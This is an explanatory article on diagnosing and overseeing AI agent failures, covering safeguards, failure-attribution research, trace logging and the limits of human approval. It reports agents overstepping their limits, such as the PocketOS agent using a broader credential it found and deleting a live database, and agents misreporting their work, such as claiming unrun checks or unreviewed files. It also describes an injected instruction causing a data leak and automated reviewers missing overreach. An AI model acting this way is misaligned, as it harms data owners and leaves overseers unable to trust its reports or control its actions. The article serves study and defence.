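In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. TV4 investigated and found that a person had deleted the material by mistake, that a backup had failed and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). Sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet had earlier blamed an AI agent that the production company had given access to the server (Örn, 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). At the time, TV4 confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about an AI agent. The raw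 footage survived, but TV4 postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027 while editors recut every episode.

TV4's version is more credible because it comes from a named executive after an investigation, whereas Aftonbladet relied on unnamed sources. Yet *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) attributes the incident to an AI agent, even though its own subheading gives TV4's explanation. Someone counting AI incidents from news reports could easily include this one by mistake.

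The Swedish case resembles PocketOS in that a single action removed valuable data and the usual backup was unavailable when people needed it. The remedies are therefore largely the same, whether a person or an agent took the action.

### Safeguards outside the model

Four safeguards work regardless of what the model writes. They would have helped to different degrees in the three cases:

| Safeguard | Invoice with false bank details | PocketOS | *The Challenge Sverige* |
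|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes, if `pay` accepts only accounts in the register | Yes, if the agent could reach only tokens for staging or for domains | Only if the person's job did not require permission to delete |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Probably | Probably not |
| Confirmation by the tool provider | Only if the clerk spots the fraud | Probably | Perhaps |
| Reversible deletion | No, but a delay on payments could help | Yes | Yes |

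Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. Someone has to work out those permissions in advance, and an agent with too few will have some requests refused. Those refusals can be dangerous. When the PocketOS agent's own credential did not work, it found a more powerful one. A narrow token therefore protects little if the agent can read a file containing a broad one, so the firm has to limit both the agent's permissions and what it can reach in its environment.

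A short-lived credential expires after a set time, such as an hour. If Crane's token for managing domains had been short-lived, it would probably have expired before the agent found it. Railway's MCP server now issues short-lived tokens after the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and it leaves no token on the user's disk. An agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed list of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. Short-lived credentials don't protect against the fraudster's email, because the assistant's access to the bank is valid when it pays. They are also inconvenient for overnight runs, when nobody is there to sign in again.

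Confirmation by the tool provider means the bank or the cloud host asks a person before it carries out a risky request. The question has to reach the person through a channel the agent cannot use, such as a text message. Asking for the name of the volume would not be enough, because the agent could type it. Crane would almost certainly have refused a request to delete his live database. But a clerk who believes Marlow has changed banks would confirm the payment to the fraudster, unless the bank also showed that the account belonged to someone else. The drawback is that every script that deletes old data has to wait for a person.

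Reversible deletion keeps data for a while after someone deletes it. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when a customer deleted them on its website, but it deleted them at once when software sent the request through its programming interface. Railway's staff knew about the difference. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, that the 48 hours applied only to the website. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to its programming interface and to the backups.

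With this delay in place, PocketOS could have restored its database within minutes of noticing the loss. But the delay covers only deletions that Railway carries out. Another customer, who accidentally deleted the tables inside a database, asked for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The customer was told that this case was very different because Railway's safeguards apply to the storage, not to commands within the database. An agent with full access to a database can therefore still empty it, so the owner needs separate backups that the agent cannot reach.

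For a bank transfer, the closest substitute is to hold the first payment to any new account for two days and notify the clerk and the supplier, using the contact details already on file. Marlow Timber would then have time to reply that it has not changed banks. A genuine new supplier would wait two days longer for its first payment.

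## Finding the cause of a failure

When people ask what caused an agent to fail, they may want to know where the error entered the run, which step would have prevented the failure if corrected, which component was defective, or who could have prevented the failure. These questions can have different answers, and each answer suggests a different repair.

### Four questions about one payment

Suppose Marlow Timber sells its sawmill in March, and account 0042-7719 goes to the buyer. Marlow tells the clerk, who confirms the change by phone and enters the new account, 0077-1503, in the register. A week later Marlow emails invoice 4630 for €2,300, giving the new account number in the email. The assistant reads the email and calls `look_up_supplier`, which returns the old number. The assistant then pays the invoice into the old account and reports it as paid. The tool had searched a copy of the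 register that the integrator's software refreshes only once a month.

| Question | Answer for invoice 4630 |
|---|---|
| Where did the error enter? | In the result of the lookup, which put the old account number into the context |
| Which step would have averted the failure if corrected? | The call to `pay`, because the model should have asked the clerk about the two account numbers |
| Which component was defective? | The copy of the register, which was out of date |
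| Who could have prevented the failure? | The integrator, by refreshing the copy daily; the bank, by comparing the account holder's name with the supplier's; perhaps the furniture maker, by having the clerk release each payment |

The model wrote the lookup call correctly, so its first mistake was to pay despite the conflicting evidence. A more careful model would have prevented this mistaken payment but left the outdated copy of the register in place for the next payment. Updating the copy would have removed that defect, but the model would still overlook conflicting evidence. A harness that allows payments only to registered accounts would not have blocked this payment, because the old account number came from the copy of the register.

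Three organisations could have stopped the payment. Investigators cannot tell from the trace alone whether any of them should have, because that is a question of blame or law.

### Naming the decisive step

Research on automatic diagnosis mostly looks for the step whose correction would have averted the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones following from the correction. If a run contains several such errors, the decisive error is the earliest. The agent that acted at that step is called the "failure-responsible agent", which means only that it took the step.

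Picking the earliest error is a convention, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different one in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. If a later agent is supposed to check the work but misses the error, they count the missed check as decisive, because catching the error there could still have saved the run. Suppose the furniture maker had added a checking agent, and it approved the payment to Marlow's old account. Zhang and colleagues' rule would select the call to `pay`, and Chen and colleagues' would select the approval.

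Zhang and colleagues built a dataset, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer real-world questions. Of these runs, 126 had at most ten steps and came from teams that a program had assembled. The other 58 had up to 130 steps and came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system of five agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step in each run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them.

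GPT-4o then tried to find the same agents and steps. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, and the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time. Even then, it found the right step in only 14.2% of runs. Random guessing would find the right step in 19% of the short runs and 4% of the long ones.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked several of them, including Claude Opus 5, to find the cause. Other methods first have the model map which earlier steps each step took information from. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses such a map to trace the failure backwards and also looks for loops in which agents make no progress. *DeFA* (Deng,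 Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from suspicious steps and traces both their sources and their later effects.

| Study | Model | Runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log at once | GPT-4o | Short and long | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, one step at a time | GPT-4o | Short and long | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Short | 66.7% | 50.8% |
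| Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Long | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Short | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | Long | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Deng and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Short and long | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages imply that they tested about half of the dataset, including only 28 long runs, so one run changes the score on long runs by 3.6 points.

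Even the best method misses the exact step in almost half of the runs. It comes within three steps in 72%, which could save a developer a lot of reading. Some of the misses may be defensible, since experts disagree about the right answer. When Chen and colleagues had experts label a different set of runs, the experts' initial agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

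The methods are more useful across many runs than for a single run. In the Magentic-One runs, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. That helps a developer decide what to improve first, but the clerk still would not know what happened to the €2,300.

High scores can also be misleading if a benchmark contains unintended clues to the answer. Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.3% of runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers planted the errors. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs and found that in all but one, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. A rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Small models trained on the benchmark's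 labels scored almost 100%, but they lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. GPT-4.1, which had no such training, lost only four. Xu and Gao did not audit the original Who&When, whose errors arose naturally.

### Where errors enter

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs, 88 from Who&When and 7 from another public collection. For each run, they recorded the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure, how it spread, what evidence contradicted it, whether anyone noticed it, and what might have stopped it.

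Errors occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In the Who&When runs, the failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later. In 42% of all runs, an agent had enough information but made a wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent claimed something it had not observed, such as a check it had never run. In 10 runs, the manager of a team gave the agents a garbled or different task instead of the real question.

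The point of entry matched the human-labelled decisive step in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs. It came earlier in 37, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption behind the decisive step. It came later in 11, mostly because the agents had fixed the labelled error and then failed from another one.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence of the error before the run failed, similar to the email with Marlow's new account number. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 they had it in their context but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

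An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and 34 runs included some response, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept relying on the same false assumption, so the same loop recurred in another form.

The sample contains only failed runs, so these figures don't show how often agents ignore evidence or fail to repair errors across all runs. When an agent notices the evidence and corrects itself, the run often succeeds and is therefore left out. In Duan and colleagues' traces, which included successful runs, agents repaired about half of their errors.

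Wang and colleagues also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to stop the failure in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining 4, the error had spread to state that the agents shared. An independent judge who read the neglected evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, and a precise task description, fixed at the start, in 67%. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards, so the percentages are informed guesses.

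The figure of 35 is probably too high for agents that act on the outside world, because in 92 of the runs no action affected a shared or outside system. Wang and colleagues describe a case from elsewhere in which an agent's action did. In a simulated company, the agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have left the account renamed. Similarly, restoring the invoice assistant would not bring back the €2,300, and a new lookup would return the old number again.

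The study also helps explain why the role of incorrect verification was unclear in the outage runs that Sebin and colleagues examined. Wang and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs, and the failures in those runs had five kinds of origin, including wrong decisions (16), fabrications (16) and garbled handoffs (6). The verifier needed to look for the source of a claimed fact in some of these runs and to check whether the team was working on the right task in others.

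### How far to trust the annotations

Claude, a language model, did the annotation. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields according to a written protocol. Using a model is a weakness, because the annotation includes finding the source of a failure, and the best automatic methods fail about half the time at a similar task.

Wang and colleagues tried the protocol on 20 runs and revised it where the categories did not fit. Every step the annotator named had to exist in the trace, and software confirmed that all records followed the required format. They also compared Claude's points of entry with the human labels. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the Who&When runs, and the researchers examined by hand the 11 runs in which Claude's point of entry came later than the human label.

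These checks make gross errors unlikely, but they do not show that the categories are right. The human labels were made to answer a different question, so they can only partly confirm the annotations. No person annotated the same runs under the protocol, and Claude rated its own confidence as high for only 38 records. So the findings that depend on interpretation, such as whether an agent had adequate information, are less certain than the counts make them seem.

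### The answer that no agent wrote

One finding does not depend on the annotator. Wang and colleagues noticed that many Magentic-One runs ended in the same way, so they searched the text of all 184 Who&When logs. Of the 58 Magentic-One runs, 26 (45%) ended because the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then issued a "final answer" that no agent had written. None of the 126 short runs ended this way.

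Human annotators attributed 4 of these 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to another agent, usually the one that browses the web. Their labels may be right, since an agent may have made a mistake long before the filter stopped the run. But a developer who relied on them would work on the browsing agent and leave the harness unfixed, so it would still make up answers after a crash. A method could also score well on these runs by attributing to an agent what the provider's filter and the harness did.

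The invoice assistant's harness could have the same defect. If it ended every run with a standard message such as "Invoice paid", the clerk would see that message even when a filter had stopped the model before it paid the invoice.

### What a trace must record

Wang and colleagues could find the filter because the logs contained the raw error message, but many traces contain much less information. When Chen and colleagues restored the missing inputs to a run from the Who&When dataset, a previously ambiguous failure became easy to locate. They estimate that in at least 21% of the dataset's cases, nobody can reliably identify the cause from the agents' outputs alone.

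They then built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs with complete traces, and removed parts of the record to measure the effect. With the full record, their best method for reading a fixed trace found the right step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the agents' inputs, and to 17% without both the inputs and the description of the system. Accuracy in identifying the right agent fell proportionally less with a partial record, from 66% to 54%.

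For the payment of invoice 4630, a useful trace would contain:

- **The exact context at each step.** It shows that the model had both account numbers when it called `pay`. A summary that says "looked up supplier" would hide the conflict.
- **Every tool call and its raw result, with the time.** This includes errors and retries, and any text that the harness added itself.
- **The versions of everything that ran.** These include the model and its settings, the standing instructions, the harness, the tools and the data behind them. Here the most important entry is the date of the register's copy, because nothing else in the trace shows that the result was out of date.
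- **Permissions and approvals.** The trace should record which accounts the assistant could pay, who had authorised that, and what the clerk saw before approving anything.
- **Effects outside the system.** The bank's payment number links the model's request to the actual transfer. Wang and colleagues note that agent frameworks often fail to record which outside effects have already happened.

Investigators need to know which version of a system was running when it failed, because the system keeps changing. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability, points out that providers change models and safety filters after release, and that the companies using them change prompts and data. The assistant an investigator inspects in May could therefore differ from the one that made a payment in March.

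The furniture maker also has to protect a complete trace and decide how long to keep it, because it contains suppliers' emails and bank details.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the failure

Running the assistant again on the same invoice may not reproduce the failure. The model may write a different call from the same context, and the copy of the register may be up to date by then. The rerun also needs a simulated bank, or it may pay the €2,300 again.

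Replaying a failed run exactly is difficult even when the recorded code is executed again without a model. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tried this with 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. With the original settings, only 42 runs gave the same outputs, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did. The mismatches came mostly from repeated logins, which created tokens with different expiry times. Under the original settings, all 41 runs with at most one login replayed exactly, compared with one of the 30 runs with more.

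Most of these differences were harmless. Compared only on database changes and test results, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets. A live agent might still react to a difference in the text, because it reads that text before choosing its next step.

Two replays can also look the same but differ in ways that matter later. In one case, both of Liu and Lu's methods passed every check, but a further program exposed a difference between the replays. The program logged out of one session and then used a token from an earlier login to try to add a row to the playlist data. It succeeded in one replay but was refused in the other, where the two tokens happened to be identical and logging out had cancelled both.

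Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar problem with saved snapshots. They saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random, restored each state five times, and continued each copy using fixed rules instead of a model. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the random number sequence. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original. Agreement among copies is therefore poor evidence that a snapshot is complete.

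### Testing a cause by changing one thing

An investigator often does not need to reproduce the failure exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that reading a finished trace cannot show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They propose restoring the state partway through the run, changing only the suspected cause and letting the agent continue. By this standard, the Who&When labels and Wang and colleagues' annotations are well-informed hypotheses, and so are the "counterfactual" checks in Liao and colleagues' method, in which a model judges what a correction would have done but nobody makes the correction.

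Suppose the integrator restores the invoice assistant to the moment after the lookup, connects it to a simulated bank and lets it continue ten times. The assistant pays the old account seven times and asks the clerk about the conflict three times. The integrator then replaces the old number in the lookup result with the new one and changes nothing else. In ten more runs, the assistant pays the right account every time. This is good evidence that the outdated result contributed to the failure. The first ten runs also show that the model detects the conflict only some of the time.

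The unchanged reruns are essential. If the assistant avoids the failure 30% of the time without any change, a useless change to its instructions has a 66% chance of appearing to work at least once in three tries. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success, so chance in the later steps could produce a false result. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns a step many times and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. This handles chance better, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that its validation used only two artificial examples.

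Repeated runs are also the practical option when a company hosts the model on its own servers, because exact replay may be impossible. They cost more, and so far they have added little to automatic diagnosis. When Chen and colleagues let their method rerun the system to test possible causes, it found the right step in 33% of runs, up from 30%.

### A model's account of its own mistake

Asking the assistant why it paid the old account takes much less work. It might reply that it trusted the register over the email, which sounds sensible and may be true. But the model writes this reply from the text in its context, much as another model would if it read the same trace. It has no separate record of how it chose the earlier call. If the harness has removed the email from the context by then, the model may leave out the conflict.

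Agents also misreport what they did, which is easier to establish than why they did it. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or did not disclose the gap.

Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the failing step in Who&When logs from the internal activity of small open models reading those logs. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short runs, while the model itself named it in at most 14%. So a model's answer can leave out information that its internal activity contains. But the models were reading other systems' logs, and the classifier had learned from labelled examples, so the experiment does not measure how well a model explains its own actions.

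A model's account can still suggest what to test. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An investigator could restore the state from before the deletion, add a clear statement that the volume holds live data, and see whether the agent still deletes the volume.

### Logs held by different companies

The trace may be split among several companies. For invoice 4630, the furniture maker has the clerk's request, the email and the bank statement. The integrator has the harness's log and knows when its software last refreshed the register's copy. The model developer knows whether it changed the model or a filter that week, and the bank knows who owns the old account. The furniture maker can see from its own records that the money went to the wrong account, but not why.

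Chen and colleagues compare having only a record of outputs to investigating an agent on another company's platform. The fall from 30% to 17% in their experiment is therefore a rough guide to what an outsider loses, although it measures a model's performance on benchmark runs, not in a real investigation. The delay can also matter. PocketOS, for example, had to wait for Railway to find out whether its data still existed.

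Engineers who run large websites have a partial solution, called distributed tracing. They attach an identifier to each request and pass it to every service that handles the request, so they can later combine the services' logs. The furniture maker's harness could put such an identifier on each model call and in the reference of each bank transfer. This works only if the other companies keep the identifier and agree to share their records. The furniture maker has to arrange that in its contracts before anything goes wrong, because afterwards each company may worry that its log will show it was at fault.

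## What human oversight can and cannot catch

Finding the cause of a wrong payment does not recover the money, so many firms also have a person oversee the agent. The person can approve each action before the harness carries it out, watch the run and interrupt it, or review the results afterwards. At the furniture maker, the clerk could approve every payment, watch the assistant on a screen with a stop button, or check the day's payments in the evening.

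Approval is the only form of oversight that always happens before the money leaves. Watching the agent helps if the clerk can react faster than it acts, but deleting PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A later review is enough for mistakes the firm can undo, such as a wrong entry in its own books, but by then a stranger who received a misdirected payment may have spent it. Oversight can also start before the run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they limited what agents could do and planned the work with them, as well as monitoring runs and reviewing results.

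### What an overseer needs

According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if they have:

- the power to change what the system does or what follows from it
- enough knowledge to recognise the risk and what would avert it
- enough self-control to stay attentive, decide and follow through
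- intentions that fit the job, meaning that they want to prevent the harm

A clerk who can see every step of a run still cannot prevent a wrong payment without a way to stop it. The clerk also needs enough information to know when to stop the run, which a prompt reading only "Pay supplier?" does not provide. Time is not a separate condition on the list, but too little of it undermines the conditions that are, because nobody can find out in five seconds whether an account number is still correct.

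### Approval and control

Firms often assume that if a human approved an action, the human controlled it. But an approval by itself shows only that somebody clicked a button. To conclude that the person had control, one has to add four premises:

1. The request showed the person what they needed to judge the action.
2. The person had the time and attention to judge it.
3. A refusal would have stopped the action.
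4. The person had reason to refuse a bad request.

Suppose a wholesaler buys the same assistant, and one clerk has to approve its 200 payments a day. On average, one payment a day is wrong. A typical request reads "Pay €1,840 to Marlow Timber, account 0042-7719, invoice 4471."

The first premise is false for many errors. The line does not show whether the timber arrived or whether the account still belongs to Marlow. If the register is out of date, checking the number against it will only confirm the mistake.

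The second premise is false for nearly all the payments. If the clerk has an hour a day to approve 200 payments, each gets 18 seconds. Finding the purchase order and calling the supplier might take three minutes per payment, or ten hours for all 200.

The third premise is the safest because the harness holds each payment until the clerk decides. But a refusal may stop only one call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies permission. To prevent workarounds such as splitting a payment, the harness should apply a refusal to the whole invoice.

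The clerk also has little reason to refuse. A clerk who approves everything is right 199 times out of 200. A refusal delays a supplier and may need explaining, while a wrong approval may not be discovered for months. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may let a result stand if they doubt they can justify the change.

The clerk controls only the payments they actually check. For the rest, approval means only that nothing on one line looked odd. The argument is much stronger for the furniture maker, where checking a dozen invoices a month at three minutes each takes 36 minutes.

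### Earlier research on automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the experience they need to step in when the automation fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces current worries about overseeing agents to this argument. For example, the wholesaler's clerk may have learned what Marlow's invoices usually looked like by entering payments by hand. After a year of clicking "Approve", the clerk may no longer notice an unusual one.

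Later research describes automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is especially likely when a system works well, because it then makes sense to attend to something else. If this has no bad consequences for a while, people can develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". A more reliable assistant can therefore make its overseer less careful. If only one payment in 2,000 were wrong, the clerk would come across an error once in ten working days and have even less reason to look for it.

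People can also trust a system too little and override correct results. One remedy for automation bias is to have the overseer judge the case before seeing the system's answer. With invoices, the clerk would look up the account first and then compare it with the one the assistant found. This takes almost as long as doing the work by hand, so it suits a few important payments better than 200 routine ones.

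### How users of coding agents behave

The most detailed figures on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This does not prove that users are careless, since most of the requests were probably safe and a careful reviewer would have approved them too.

In an experiment from the same report, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

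That drop looks like approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests as the requests accumulate. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compares different people, and those who click quickly may also reach 50 requests more often. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than they would on their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to support making automatic approval the default. But Willison (2026), who wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make agents safe.

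Many users stop approving individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

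Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that users switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary as they gain experience. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks or let through more mistakes and have to interrupt the agent later. Claude classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing technical context or a correction, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures do not measure how many errors passed without an interruption.

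Approval can fail whether people switch it off or leave it on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents caused with files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For instance, a request to run a script called `setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

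### Whether people notice errors

Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people find errors when they have time to look. They had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). When the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem, participants readily found it.

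In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check, but they examined something relevant to the task in only 40. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and understood it in 30.

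In 79% of the cases where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A firm therefore learns little by asking its clerk how sure they are that yesterday's payments were correct.

Agents' logs can add to this false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one participant believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. In another task, 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer.

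In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but not noticeably more often, and those who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often cited the agent's reasonable process. The clerk could likewise overlook a payment to an outdated account because every step in the trace looks correct.

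### Better requests

Approvals work better when the request contains the evidence needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy individual invoice records into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains records the user wanted to keep private.

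Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers requests of this kind, half of them unsafe, in one of four displays. The last column below applies the median decision time to the wholesaler's 200 payments:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Time for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 54 min |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 78 min |
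| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 129 min |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 111 min |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 8 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from 20 points fewer to 4 points more. When people had to connect several steps to see the problem, they approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these displays.

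Better requests also take more time and lead reviewers to refuse more legitimate actions. At the rates in the table, the wholesaler's clerk would spend about an hour more each day and hold back 28 good payments instead of 17. The clerk would probably also miss a larger share of unsafe requests than the volunteers did, because only one in 200 of the clerk's requests is unsafe, compared with half of the volunteers'.

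### When approval works

Human approval is still useful despite these failures. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests for single actions, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts. Some of these rejections may be a matter of taste, but they show that people do not approve everything automatically. A plan is also easier to judge than a single command in the middle of a run.

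Skill and feedback seem to help too. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of that increase.

An obvious failure can also make people more careful, at least briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so this result only hints at an effect.

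Approval is most valuable for rare actions with serious consequences that the overseer can recognise, such as deleting a live database. Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls from customers' systems, and Claude judged only 0.8% of them to be irreversible. If only those needed approval, people would review eight calls in every thousand. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone.

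### Choosing what people see

Payments are hard to undo, so the wholesaler needs another way to decide which of the 200 the clerk should check. Whether checking only some of them makes oversight safer depends on how quickly people tire and how well the software picks out the risky ones.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity of review requests. Each request beyond that lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 requests, the fewest dangerous actions (22%) got through when the software sent the reviewer 72% of all actions. When it sent every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through.

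By the same formula, the wholesaler's clerk would be reliable for the first 50 payments and catch only one error in five from the 90th payment on. If the wrong payment is equally likely to come at any point in the day, the clerk has about a 48% chance of catching it. If software instead shows the clerk only the 40 payments it rates riskiest, the clerk will catch the wrong one whenever it is among them. This is safer than having the clerk check every payment only if the software includes the wrong one more than 48% of the time.

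Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and did not measure it in people. The assumption probably overestimates how well a fresh reviewer performs, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. The argument depends only on attention declining with load, but the point at which selection becomes worthwhile depends on the actual numbers.

One experiment found no benefit from showing people fewer approval requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these seven. In another group, a model approved eight harmless actions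 itself and referred the other ten, including all seven, to the participants, who approved 46% of the seven.

Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit at 200 requests. Some approvals may also have been sensible. For example, 88% of participants who decided on every action allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, although this was not part of the task.

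A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that came up. Yan did not assign all members of this group at random, and not all of them saw the same requests, so the comparison with the other groups is less certain. The wholesaler would do better with rules that settle a case in advance, such as refusing any payment to an unregistered account.

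Software that reviews actions can be more useful when it selects cases for people to review than when people double-check its decisions. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer on the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so combining their judgment with the software's would have raised the total to 89.6%. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated reviewer also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and recommends careful human review for high-stakes work.

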